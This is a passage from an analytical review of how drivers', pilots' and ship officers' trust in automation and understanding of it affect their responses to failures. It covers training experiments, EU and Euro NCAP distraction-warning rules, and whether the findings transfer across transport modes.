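| Victor and colleagues | One rating after the obstacle | Crashing | Higher ratings among those who crashed |
| Ebinger and colleagues | One question, eight times per drive | Risk and failures | Lower under risk; fell after a failure, then recovered |
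| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | 12 statements before and after, three after each drive | Warnings, traffic and failures | Fell after failures, most without a warning |
| Vlakveld and colleagues | Trust in the system's reliability | Glances at latent hazards | No significant link |
| Dixit and colleagues | None (inferred from distance driven) | Reaction time | Longer reactions after more distance |

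A questionnaire is the most direct way to measure an attitude, but the answer depends on when researchers ask. A rating given before a failure can predict how someone will react to it, but one given afterwards may be a judgement on what happened. Asking repeatedly, as Ebinger and colleagues did, shows how trust changes, but it may also remind drivers to be careful.

Measuring gaze avoids relying on drivers' descriptions of their own attention, which the San Antonio driver apparently misjudged. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, and those with low trust looked more often at areas relevant to driving. But gaze measures monitoring, which varies for many reasons besides trust. The Volvo experiments also show that a driver can look straight at an obstacle and still expect the car to deal with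 it. Such drivers would have seemed safely engaged if only their gaze had been measured.

Other researchers infer trust from reliance. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) reports that "objective trust" fell after 38 drivers experienced two screen failures in a simulated automated car. Drivers took over and stopped their side task more often when the screen showed a ransomware message than when the turn signals silently disappeared from it. This may reflect lower trust, but a ransomware message is also much easier to notice.

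Inferring trust from behaviour makes it impossible to test whether trust causes that behaviour. *Do you trust me?* reports that most drivers did not intervene when their car suddenly swerved to avoid a hazard. The drivers were not asked about trust. The paper's conclusion that they trusted the system rests on their inaction and on earlier research linking trust to inaction. They may have trusted the system, but drivers who were too surprised to move would not have intervened either. It would be circular to cite their inaction as evidence that trusting drivers fail to act.

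Some questionnaires also mix trust with understanding. After each drive, Correa-Jullian and colleagues averaged drivers' ratings of how well they could understand the system, how far they agreed with its decision, and how trustworthy they found it. A driver who finds the car trustworthy but hard to understand gets a middling score, as does one who understands it well but distrusts it. Testing the Delft claim requires measuring trust and understanding separately. The measure of understanding should test what drivers know, whereas the signallers rated their own understanding.

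## Experiments that changed what operators knew

Researchers could not use the trust ratings from the Volvo experiments to separate trust from understanding. They can do so by preparing some people better than others and comparing how trust relates to reactions in each group. Payre and colleagues did roughly this in the simulator study that linked trust to slow reactions. They found the link only among drivers who had the simpler of two types of practice.

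### Three minutes of practice

*Conduite complètement automatisée*, a doctoral thesis (Payre, 2015), describes a study in which 69 drivers used a simulated car that steered, overtook and controlled its own speed on a motorway at 130 km/h. All of them first practised for three minutes. With simple practice, drivers switched the automation on, watched it drive and took over once when prompted. With elaborate practice, drivers also experienced overtaking and took over twice, once as an alarm sounded and the automation switched itself off.

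During the 18-minute drive that followed, a voice and a screen announced that the automation had failed, and the car stopped steering and gradually lost speed. Payre timed how long drivers took to use the wheel or a pedal. After the drive, they rated their trust in the automation from 1 to 7.

With simple practice, trust and response time had a correlation of 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With elaborate practice, the correlation was −0.08. The averages, spreads and correlations in the thesis imply roughly these response times:

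| Trust rating | Simple practice | Elaborate practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 s | 4.2 s |
| 5 | 4.4 s | 4.1 s |
| 6 | 5.3 s | 4.0 s |

With simple practice, each additional point of trust was associated with a delay about 0.9 seconds longer. A car at 130 km/h travels about 32 metres in 0.9 seconds.

The slowest responses came from drivers with both high trust and little preparation, the kind of pattern the Delft claim predicts. High trust alone does not explain the pattern, because trusting drivers were not slow in both groups. Poor preparation alone does not explain it either, because drivers with simple practice were not significantly slower on average than the other group (4.4 and 4.1 seconds). Trust also had no significant link with response time when the car announced a planned handover, which makes sense if trust mainly slows people who do not expect a failure.

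The claim does not predict the top row of the table, where wary drivers responded faster after simple practice than after elaborate practice. This difference may be due to chance, since few drivers with simple practice probably rated their trust as low as 4.

The correlations also don't establish that trust slowed the drivers' reactions. Payre randomly assigned people to a type of practice but could not assign them a level of trust. The drivers rated their trust after the breakdown, so their reactions may have influenced the ratings, as in the Volvo experiments. Drivers with elaborate practice had already taken over in response to an alarm, so the breakdown may have startled them less and had less effect on their ratings. The correlation could then disappear in their group even if trust had not slowed anyone in the other group.

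Payre also did not test what the drivers knew, and neither practice session explained how the automation worked. Payre thought that some drivers might not have realised at once that "system failure" referred to the car and not to the simulator. Elaborate practice may have helped simply by teaching people what an alarm meant. *Fully Automated Driving* (2015), the journal article about the study, sensibly concludes that drivers should learn how the automation works, but the experiment did not test this advice.

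### Explaining how the car works

Payre's next experiment, published as *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, came closer to testing that advice. It put 113 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself at up to 110 km/h. Drivers in the elaborate training group read a text about the car's abilities and limits, including its reliance on lane markings to steer. They answered questions about the text, watched a video of less than two minutes and then did a practice drive. During the drive, leaves covered the lane markings, and the car gave a warning that its reliability was low and wandered between lanes for 20 seconds. Drivers in the simple training group only practised switching the automation on and off.

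All the drivers then made the same 23-minute trip, with two breakdowns. About half of them solved puzzles on paper while the car drove.

| | Simple training | Elaborate training |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time, first breakdown | 5.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Average response time, second breakdown | 3.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Average number of looks at the road during ten minutes of puzzles | 50 | 22 |
| Drivers who looked at least 70 times | 29% | 4% |

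Drivers with elaborate training also reported more trust in the car and watched the road less, yet they responded faster. This is hard to explain if trust always slows people down, but it is compatible with the Delft claim.

But an alarm announced both breakdowns. Drivers with elaborate training looked up about every 27 seconds on average, compared with every 12 seconds for the others. An alarm makes up for much of that difference by telling people when to look. If the car had failed silently, like the navigation system on Royal Majesty, the better-trained drivers might have noticed later than the others. The experiment supports this training for failures that the car can announce, but doesn't show whether it helps with silent ones.

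The thesis abstract states that elaborate training moderated overtrust, but both the ratings and the drivers' glances at the road suggest that it increased trust. Payre's more detailed summary explains the results better, saying that the training reduced excessive distrust. But it is debatable whether drivers should have trusted this car more, because it broke down twice in 23 minutes.

Experiencing a breakdown may have taught drivers more than the training did. Drivers given simple training responded an average of 1.8 seconds faster at the second breakdown than at the first. At the first breakdown, drivers given elaborate training responded an average of 0.9 seconds faster than those given simple training. But the second breakdown happened in slow traffic with cars ahead, which may have made drivers act more quickly.

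Before the main trip, Payre also asked drivers whether they could control the automation, had received enough information and knew how to use it. The average answer was about 6 out of 7, with no significant difference between drivers who had read about the car's limits and those who had not.

The elaborate training combined a text, a video and extra practice, so it is unclear which of them helped. Training did not significantly affect whether drivers took over when the car reported low reliability during the trip. Most drivers in both groups took over, perhaps because the message contained all the information they needed.

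### Twelve officers and a failing autopilot

The evidence from shipping is similar, but there is much less of it. *Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations* (Pazouki, Forbes and colleagues, 2018) examines how deck officers respond when automation fails. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' account of the study, an autopilot failed subtly in a ship simulator while a questionnaire distracted the officers. Five of the six officers with prior training noticed the failure, but only one of the six without it did.

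The apparent effect is large, but it could be due to chance. If training made no difference, the same six people would have noticed anyway. There are 924 ways to choose six people from twelve. In 37 of them, at least five of the six are trained officers, and in another 37, at least five are untrained. A difference this large in either direction would therefore arise by chance in 74 of 924 cases, or 8%. This is a two-sided Fisher exact test, and p ≈ 0.08 is above the usual 5% threshold.

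A different response from one untrained officer could have changed the conclusion. The p-value would have been 0.24 if a second untrained officer had noticed the failure, and 0.015 if none had. The result agrees with the larger driving experiments, but it is weak evidence by itself.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also cite the study as evidence against an effect of trust. The officers' trust did not correlate with how quickly they recognised the failure, and the person who trusted the autopilot most was the fastest. But only six people noticed the failure. If the comparison covers just those six, the correlation would need to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

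The officer who trusted the autopilot and reacted quickly does not necessarily contradict the Delft claim either. Five of the six who noticed had training, so this officer probably did too, and the claim does not imply that someone who trusts and understands an autopilot will react slowly.

### Reading about a system and using it

Koustanai, Mas and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarization with a Forward Collision Warning on driving simulator*, compared learning a system's limits through experience with just reading about them. The system sounded an alarm when a driver got too close to the vehicle ahead. It did not work below 50 km/h or react to stopped vehicles, and it sometimes gave unnecessary alarms, for example while the driver was overtaking.

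Two groups read a description of the system that covered several of its limits. Seven drivers in one group then used the system in simulated traffic that included relevant alarms, needless alarms and hazards without an alarm. The 12 drivers in the other group drove in the same traffic with the system off. A control group of ten did not read the description but drove in the same traffic, so all three groups had similar driving practice.

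In the test, drivers did a distracting visual task while keeping to about 90 km/h. At the end, the vehicle ahead braked hard.

| Preparation | Warning system on during the test | Drivers | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about the system and used it | Yes | 7 | 0% |
| Only read about it | Yes | 12 | 20% |
| Neither | No | 10 | 40% |

Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a version that Koustanaï and colleagues published in 2012, with 28 drivers and the same collision rates. They correctly say that the control group had no contact with the system, but these drivers also had no warning in the test. Their 40% collision rate therefore shows how people drove without the system, not how they used it without understanding it.

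Only the comparison between 0% and 20% shows what experience adds to reading, and it involves very few collisions, since 20% of a group of 12 is only two or three drivers. If the true collision rate were 20% in both groups, seven drivers would all avoid a collision about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

Other measurements are better evidence that experience helped. Drivers who had used the system kept a longer distance from the vehicle ahead before anything happened, and braked more gently when something did. Koustanai and colleagues think this was partly because the drivers had become less confident in their own driving. Practice may have made them drive more safely by showing them how easily they could make mistakes, rather than by helping them understand the alarm better.

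Drivers who knew about needless alarms still responded to them in one risky way. The system sounded a needless alarm as drivers came up behind a slow heavy vehicle that they meant to overtake. Drivers with the system on pulled out after about 6 seconds, compared with almost 16 seconds in the control group, so they had less time to look for oncoming traffic. Those who had practised with such alarms also pulled out sooner than the control group.

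### A weak system that people trusted

In Payre's second experiment, drivers trusted the car more after learning about its limits. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues found the same effect with a much less capable car in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (2018). Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car and held an emergency stop button. On each ten-minute run, the car encountered up to five hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into its path. One version of the car could handle one of the five hazards, and another could handle four.

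Participants scored points for the time the car drove itself and for necessary stops, and lost points for needless stops. If the car crashed, they lost 10,000 points and the run ended. Between the first and second runs, a researcher explained in everyday language what the car could not do and why. For example, the researcher told them that the car had a cheap camera that worked badly in fog or bright light. The researcher also gave them enough background to work out other situations where it might fail.

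| | Car that handled one hazard in five | Car that handled four in five |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 12 |
| Average trust before the explanation | 32% | 54% |
| Average trust after it | 65% | 71% |
| Participants who crashed before it | 21 | 6 or 7 |
| Participants who crashed after it | 8 | 5 |

Khastgir and colleagues interpret the ratings as better calibrated trust, which is doubtful by Lee and See's definitions. The two cars differed greatly in what they could do, yet after the explanation the difference in trust between them shrank from 22 percentage points to 5, which is poorer resolution.

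The wording of the question may explain the high ratings. The researchers told participants that trusting a system means believing that it "does what it says on the box". By that definition, participants could trust a car that failed exactly where they had been told it would. They may have rated how far they believed the explanation, while knowing that the car needed their help. The number of needless stops supports this. It rose from about 0.5 to 2.7 per run with the weaker car, and people who expect a car to cope would not behave that way.

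The fall in crashes with the weaker car is impressive, but the explanation always came between the two runs, so participants had also had a run of practice before the second. Khastgir and colleagues used a control group of 15 people to check whether practice alone changed trust. These participants made one run with each car, without any explanation, and their trust did not change significantly between runs. The paper gives no crash figures for this group, so practice may account for some of the fall in crashes. The rise in needless stops is also partly due to the design, because every first run with the weaker car ended in a crash, which left participants less time to press the button.

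Most of the crashes happened because people pressed the button too late. They had learned which situations could cause trouble, but the car didn't show whether it had detected a particular hazard, and one participant complained about the lack of warnings. A driver in this position still has to wait and see what the car will do, as some of the Volvo drivers did.

### Rehearsed failures and new ones

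Training for one failure may not prepare people for another. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe two aviation studies, Casner and colleagues (2013) and McKinney and Davis (2003), in which pilots faced abnormal events. The pilots responded well when an event unfolded as it had in training, but inappropriately when it came in a new and unexpected way. Both studies suggest that training scenarios are too predictable.

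Most of the other experiments tested people on situations close to those in the training. Payre's drivers practised taking over and then had to take over. The drivers who had used the collision warning had already experienced a vehicle ahead braking as hard as the one in the final test. These results show that people can learn a response, but they are weaker evidence that people gained an understanding they could use elsewhere. Khastgir and colleagues did try to teach the reasons behind the car's limits, but they too tested people on hazards that the explanation had prepared them for.

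Experiencing failures may still have a more general benefit. According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues (2006) found that people became less complacent after experiencing automation failures in training. Masalonis (2003) found that trained people handled conflicts better, probably because they knew the automation's reliability varied and were more cautious. Payre's drivers, by contrast, became more trusting and less watchful after training but still responded faster. Training can apparently improve performance whether it makes people more or less wary, so lower trust cannot be the only reason it works.

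The benefit may also fade. Khastgir and colleagues cite Beggiato and Krems (2013) to argue that drivers who start with wrong information need extra mental effort to correct it once they start using the system. Drivers can also forget correct information about limits they never encounter, as the first section described. The studies by Payre and by Khastgir and colleagues tested people in the same session as the training, before they had much chance to forget.

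*Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022) proposes an experiment that would address several of these problems, but reports no results. One group would train in a simulator on routine situations only, and another would also train on extreme ones, such as icy roads and automation failures. About a month later, both groups would face some situations from their training and some new ones. Miller would measure their mental models, trust and reliance separately.

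Even this design would vary only the training, not trust. Trust is hard to vary on its own because the obvious way to lower it, letting people see the automation fail, also teaches them about its limits. Researchers could instead change the system's reputation, for example by telling a random half of the drivers that it had scored well in independent tests, and teach half of each group about a specific limit. After checking that trust and knowledge differed as intended, they could compare how the four groups respond when the car reaches that limit.

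## Rules that monitor drivers and rules that inform them

Regulators have two main ways to make partial driving automation safer. They can require the car to check whether the driver is watching the road, which could help regardless of what the driver believes about the system. They can also control how manufacturers name, advertise and explain the system, so that drivers know what it cannot do.

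### The European distraction warning

The European Union requires new cars to track the driver's eyes and give a warning if the driver looks away from the road for too long. The requirement has applied since 7 July 2024, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). It covered only new models at first. According to the NTSB, it extended to all new cars in July 2026.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add up to 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

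By default, only a gaze more than 30 degrees below eye level counts as looking down. If a screen is 75 cm in front of the driver's eyes, only the part more than about 43 cm below eye level counts (75 × tan 30° ≈ 43). Looking at the windows or within 10 degrees of them doesn't count, so the car doesn't have to warn a driver who stares out of a side window.

The car also does not have to add up short looks away from the road. A momentary glance elsewhere must not restart the timer, but the manufacturer decides how long a glance can last and still count as momentary, and can set that limit as low as 0.05 seconds. A timer that restarts after a 0.2-second look at the road, like Ford's, could therefore comply.

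Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The car may also switch it off while partial automation is active, if the automation has its own "appropriate driver monitoring system". The NTSB writes that the EU requires distraction warnings during partial automation as well as manual driving, but under this exception a system could apply its own time limits instead.

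In March 2026, countries in the UN's vehicle standards forum voted 35 to 0 to adopt a similar rule, Regulation No. 183 on distraction warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). They based it on the EU rule.

### Euro NCAP's stricter limits

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe with up to five stars, sets stricter limits. Its rating is voluntary (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026), so a manufacturer that doesn't meet these limits loses points but can still sell the car.

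Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds, and a short distraction as repeated looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The car must warn the driver as soon as it classes them as distracted, unless it relies on other responses to earn its points. Manufacturers may use a different method of detecting short distractions. The July 2026 version of the protocol keeps these limits.

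Palao, describing how Euro NCAP chose these categories, writes that the link with crash risk is best understood for single long looks. Euro NCAP also counts repeated short looks because switching attention back and forth raises the risk too at some point.

A short distraction ends when the driver has watched the road for long enough to take in the situation. The protocol doesn't specify how long that is, but the NTSB puts it at 2 seconds. On that basis, a driver could look away for 2.9 seconds, watch the road for 2 seconds and repeat indefinitely without a warning. That driver would be looking away 59% of the time, compared with 96% under Ford's rule.

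### The San Antonio crash under each rule

In the 30 seconds before the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, the driver looked away for at least 10 seconds, or 14 to 20 by the NTSB's count. Ford's system warned him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for 5 or possibly 8 seconds. The table uses 5 seconds, which puts the start of his last long look away at 13 seconds before impact.

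| Rule | Warning during the last long look away | Warning in the last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: 5 seconds, restarted by a 0.2-second look at the road | 8 seconds before impact (270 m) | None |
| EU: 3.5 seconds, if he was looking down far enough | 9.5 seconds before impact (about 320 m) | None |
| Euro NCAP: a single look of 3 seconds | 10 seconds before impact (about 330 m) | None |
| Euro NCAP: 10 seconds in total within 30, restarted by a 2-second look at the road | Uncertain | Uncertain |

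The stricter limits on single looks would have warned him up to 2 seconds sooner. This might have helped, but Ford's warning already left him enough time to stop, and he went back to looking at the screen. In the last five seconds he never looked away for more than 1.6 seconds, so a limit on single looks could not have produced another warning.

A running total might have done so, depending on how long he watched the road between his looks away, but the data do not cover all of that time.

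- If he never watched the road for 2 seconds without a break after the first warning, the total would have reached 10 seconds at least 8 seconds before impact. The car would have warned him no later than Ford's system did.
- If he did so before the last long look away but not after it, the total would have restarted. It would then have reached 10 seconds in the last 2.6 seconds before impact, if at all, which is too late to stop.
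- If he did so after Ford's second warning, the total would have been only about 4 seconds at impact, and he would have had no further warning.

If the final long look away lasted 8 seconds, Euro NCAP's 3-second limit would have produced a warning 13 seconds before impact. In the second case above, the running total would also have reached 10 seconds at an earlier point, between 6 and 2.6 seconds before impact.

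Euro NCAP's total is better at detecting this behaviour when it continues. A driver who kept looking away 80% of the time, as this one did in the last five seconds, would reach 10 seconds of looking away after 12.5 seconds, whereas Ford's timer would keep restarting. But it is uncertain whether the total would have prevented this crash.

### Limits of the warnings

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2025) lets manufacturers extend a 3-second limit to 4.5 seconds while the car is steering and controlling its speed. They must still apply the 3-second limit in at least one situation where attention is critical, such as complex traffic.

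This makes some sense, since constant warnings on an empty motorway would annoy people. But tightening the limit can require the car to recognise a critical situation, such as a vehicle less than about 3 seconds ahead. The Ford in Philadelphia did not register the stationary car in its lane until 0.4 seconds before impact, so its software could not have tightened the limit in time.

The same protocol offers bonus points for a lock-out, which disables the automation for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within 30 minutes. The threat of losing the automation gives drivers a reason to pay attention that a chime does not.

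The test conditions are also easier than those in San Antonio, where the car was travelling at 120 km/h with automation on. In Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), testers check the warnings at 20 to 80 km/h in a straight line, normally without adaptive cruise control or lane centring. To test short distractions, they follow a pattern of glances based on the manufacturer's description of how the car detects such distractions.

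Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests that a camera system should detect 80% of most types of long distraction and 60% of short ones, with one false alert per 20 hours of driving for each type. A car can pass without reaching these figures, and a system that just reached them would still miss 40% of short distractions.

A more sensitive system would probably also give more false alerts, which Parasuraman and Riley identified as a common reason people reject automation. Euro NCAP has begun to take this into account and, under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), may withhold the points for driver monitoring if testers find serious problems with drivers' acceptance of the system on the road.

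Euro NCAP awards some points to cars that give a collision warning or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away, whether or not the driver responds to a distraction warning. At 120 km/h, a car covers almost 7 metres in that time. A car that does this may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged one. Earlier warnings or braking help with hazards that the car can detect, but in the two BlueCruise crashes the main problem was that the car did not identify the hazard in time.

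### Rules on names, manuals and advertising

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. Besides the owner's manual, manufacturers must provide free information that explains to non-specialists what the system does, where its limits are and what the driver must do. They must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. The regulation also requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged. It applies in the EU, but the United States and China are not parties to the agreement behind it.

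Euro NCAP turns similar principles into points:

| Item | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 10 | A word such as "assist"; a neutral name earns 5, and one containing "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive" earns none |
| Marketing | 5 | No suggestion that the system does more than it can, for example through pictures of drivers with their hands off the wheel |
| Quick start guide | 5 | Basic operation and limits, with 2 of the points for a tutorial on the car's own screen |
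| Handbook | 5 | Intended use, limits and the need for constant attention |

By these criteria, the name "Autopilot" would earn no points and "BlueCruise" would presumably earn 5. A handbook that omitted Ford's 65 mph rule should also lose points, if the testers knew about the rule.

These 25 points form a quarter of the score for driver engagement. Driver monitoring, clear displays of the active mode, and cooperation between driver and car in steering make up the rest. Euro NCAP then compares driver engagement with how well the car itself performs, and counts only the lower score:

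assistance competence = the lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement

A car that scores 90 for vehicle assistance and 60 for driver engagement therefore gets 60. Its manufacturer can't raise that score by improving the automation unless it also does more to keep the driver involved. This scoring rule is a sensible response to Bainbridge's argument that reliable automation makes the operator's job harder.

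However, a car loses fairly few points for misleading information. A poor name and misleading advertising take away 15 points, which leaves up to 85 for driver engagement. With 75 out of 100 for backup safety features, the car would still reach the 160 points needed for the top grade, "very good". Euro NCAP sets no minimum score for consumer information, but it is stricter about attention. A car that offers partial automation must earn at least half the points for monitoring, and half for cooperation in steering, before driver monitoring can count towards its star rating.

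China has concentrated on advertising so far. After a Xiaomi car using driver assistance crashed in March 2025, killing three people, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which would set requirements for system performance and driver monitoring. In July 2026, Chinese regulators were still considering tighter oversight, according to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026).

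In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend sales because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving.

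The California case establishes that regulators can make a company change a name, but not that owners will then rely on the system less.

### Whether better explanation is enough

In a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, published in July 2026 and reported by Reuters, 30% said that misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance contributed most to safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do.

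The survey collected opinions, so it is weak evidence about what causes crashes. It also combined misunderstanding and misuse in one answer, although drivers can misuse systems they understand. The call for better explanation came from Ignacio Alvarez, head of research and development at Brembo, the brake manufacturer that paid for the survey. He said companies must make sure the systems "are really explained to the end-user".

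The NTSB is more doubtful. It calls familiarity with a system and its limits only an initial step, and refers to "the limited effectiveness of directives and warnings against driver disengagement". To show how far drivers depart from instructions, it cites a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) of systems that require hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph.

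The experiments support some of this doubt. Payre's training helped when an alarm signaled the failure, but some of the Volvo drivers still hit an obstacle after a class about the car's limits. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because most of those who crashed had been watching the road. Such drivers need an accurate belief about what the car will do, and limits on looking away can't replace it.

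The NTSB would prefer manufacturers to design systems that keep drivers involved. It cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on cars that let the driver share the steering. Drivers can feel that these cars stay less precisely in the middle of the lane, which discourages overreliance. Drivers learn from daily experience that the automation is imperfect, so the design may improve both their attention and their beliefs about the automation. The design works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

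### Evidence on crashes

No published study appears to show that either kind of rule has reduced crashes. The EU requirement has covered all new cars only since July 2026, and the UN's distraction rule is newer. Euro NCAP's guidance on detection rates is about how often a camera detects distraction, not how often a warning prevents a collision.

The closest evidence is a 2024 study, cited by the NTSB, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash avoidance features, such as automatic braking. Partial automation did not lower crash rates after the researchers allowed for other factors, such as headlight quality. They did not compare different kinds of monitoring or information, so the study does not show whether better rules would have changed the result.

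The Insurance Institute and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that tests cars, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, but good ratings do not prove safety either. A useful test would compare crash rates in the same model before and after a change to its warnings. This requires reliable records of when automation was on, and manufacturers in the United States do not have to record that.

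## Whether the pattern holds across transport modes and beyond

Rules on distraction warnings and product names apply only to road vehicles. In the Delft paper, Papadimitriou and colleagues made a much broader claim, that their results on high trust and poor understanding are "transferrable to all domains", meaning road, air, sea and rail. But the literature they reviewed contains very little about ships or trains.

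### What the review included

Papadimitriou and colleagues searched three databases for papers in English, combining terms for automation, safety, a type of transport and a human factor such as trust. The search on trust returned 410 results. The search on situation awareness returned 399, of which 353 concerned aviation or road transport, 28 shipping and 18 rail. The reviewers then screened titles, abstracts and full texts, and followed up references in the papers they kept.

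The review excluded military transport because the military operates under different conditions. It did not apply this rule strictly, since one of its aviation studies on trust used simulated air-to-ground targeting missions. It also excluded studies of people other than the operator, such as traffic controllers. This ruled out research on railway signallers, although they work with automation every day.

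| | Entries on all topics | Entries on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 41 | 8 |
| Air | 21 | 5 |
| Sea | 9 | 1 |
| Rail | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 15 |

The review contains fewer separate studies than entries, because it counts a study once for each topic it covers. A ship simulator experiment by Pazouki and colleagues, with twelve officers, appears under trust, situation awareness, takeovers and training. It accounts for four of the nine maritime entries, so the maritime evidence comes from only six works.

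The three rail entries are the taped whistle at Chase, a simulator study of time pressure on train drivers, and a case study of the Helsinki metro. None tests whether train drivers who trust automation more watch it less or react later.

Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies used simulators, that many had small samples, and that they did not systematically assess the studies' quality. They also call their judgements about transferability preliminary.

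### An inference from separate findings

As the review describes them, none of the included studies measured both operators' trust in the automation and their knowledge of it, then compared the combinations. The review lists overreliance and not understanding automation as separate causes of poor situation awareness. Its evidence on understanding includes interviews by Trösterer and colleagues (2017), in which pilots stressed that they need to understand the modes to judge whether the automation is working correctly.

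Three of the studies come close to testing the pattern. Payre and colleagues found that trusting drivers reacted more slowly only if they had received the simpler practice. Pazouki and colleagues recorded officers' trust and training, but studied too few people to separate the two. Dorneich and colleagues (2017) gave pilots an aid that recommended where to divert a flight. The pilots were equally confident in the aid whether its information was good or poor. They spent little time checking for missing information, and did worse when the information was poor. These pilots trusted the aid without knowing how good its information was at that moment, which is not quite the same as misunderstanding how it works.

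The combination is therefore the reviewers' own inference, and it can mean two things. On the weaker reading, an operator with both problems is in more danger than an operator with one, which is likely if each problem does harm separately. On the stronger reading, poor understanding makes high trust dangerous when it would otherwise do little harm.

Suppose that operators miss 10% of automation failures, and that high trust or poor understanding alone raises this to 20%. If the two effects add up, operators with both problems will miss 30%, whereas under the stronger reading they will miss well over 30%. Only a study that includes all four combinations of high or low trust and good or poor understanding can distinguish the two readings, and Payre's result is the only one in the review that clearly favours the stronger one.

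### The review's own criteria

Papadimitriou and colleagues sort findings into three grades:

- **Transferable:** studies in at least two types of transport gave similar results, or there is a lot of research on at least one type and no obvious reason why the others should differ.
- **Potentially transferable:** studies in at least two types gave partly contradictory results, or there is a lot of research but also reason to think that differences between types matter.
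- **Not transferable:** there is little research, or research on only one type, or the types differ substantially, or the finding is irrelevant elsewhere.

The reviewers put the effects of overreliance in the top grade because studies of roads and aviation mostly agree. But a road study by Vlakveld and colleagues and a maritime study by Pazouki and colleagues found no significant effect of trust, and the one rail example concerns too little reliance. These results better fit the reviewers' definition of the middle grade.

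The reviewers cite both of these null results, but only when they discuss distrust, where they call the evidence mixed and conclude that no lessons can be transferred yet. A study that finds no link between trust and performance counts equally against harm from high trust and harm from low trust, so they should also have considered these results when they discussed high trust.

The null results are not strong evidence, particularly the one based on six officers. The effects of overreliance are well supported on roads and in aviation but have hardly been tested at sea or on rails, so they may still transfer to those modes.

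The claim about the combination of high trust and poor understanding has less support. If Payre's drivers are the only real test, the criteria give it the lowest grade, because the research covers only one type of transport. That grade would be misleading because it doesn't distinguish a finding that nobody has tested elsewhere from one that has failed elsewhere. The Royal Majesty and Asiana accidents give some reason to expect the combination to matter at sea and in the air, so "potentially transferable" seems the fairest description for this claim too.

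### Where the 77% figure comes from

According to the review's introduction, 77% of incidents in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are related to overreliance on automation. If this were true, overreliance would be by far the most common problem that pilots report.

The figure appears to come from a 1994 analysis by Mosier, Skitka and Korte, but that analysis covered only incidents in which overreliance was already suspected. It found a probable failure of monitoring in 77% of them. If, for example, investigators suspected overreliance in 30 of 1,000 incidents, and monitoring failed in 23 of those 30, those 23 would be 77% of the suspected cases but only 2.3% of all incidents.

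The review also reports a far lower figure from the same NASA database. Jones and Endsley (1996) studied 143 incidents and attributed 2.77% of the errors in situation awareness to overreliance on automation. This figure is hard to reconcile with 77%. However, it is a share of one kind of error, so it doesn't show how common overreliance is among all incidents either.

Accident data also point to a lower figure. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that inadequate interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. This category is broader than overreliance because it can also include crews who misunderstood a mode or entered the wrong value.

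Reporting to the NASA system is voluntary, so its percentages don't measure how often a problem occurs in flight, as MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* notes. The system may also miss many of the incidents most relevant to the Delft claim, because pilots are unlikely to report a failure they never noticed.

### Why the problem should carry over

The best argument that the pattern holds beyond one transport mode is that people bring the same attention, memory and expectations to every kind of automation. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris list the psychological factors that investigators have identified in aircraft accidents involving automation. These include boredom and inattention when there is little to do, strain when there is too much, automation that does not behave as pilots expect, and overreliance. They argue that none of these problems is "domain-specific" and that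 drivers should expect them too.

They wrote this in the 2000s, when the car systems they discussed were mostly adaptive cruise control and collision warnings. Later crashes of cars with partial automation support their prediction, at least about inattention and overreliance. Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants has held up similarly on ships and in aircraft.

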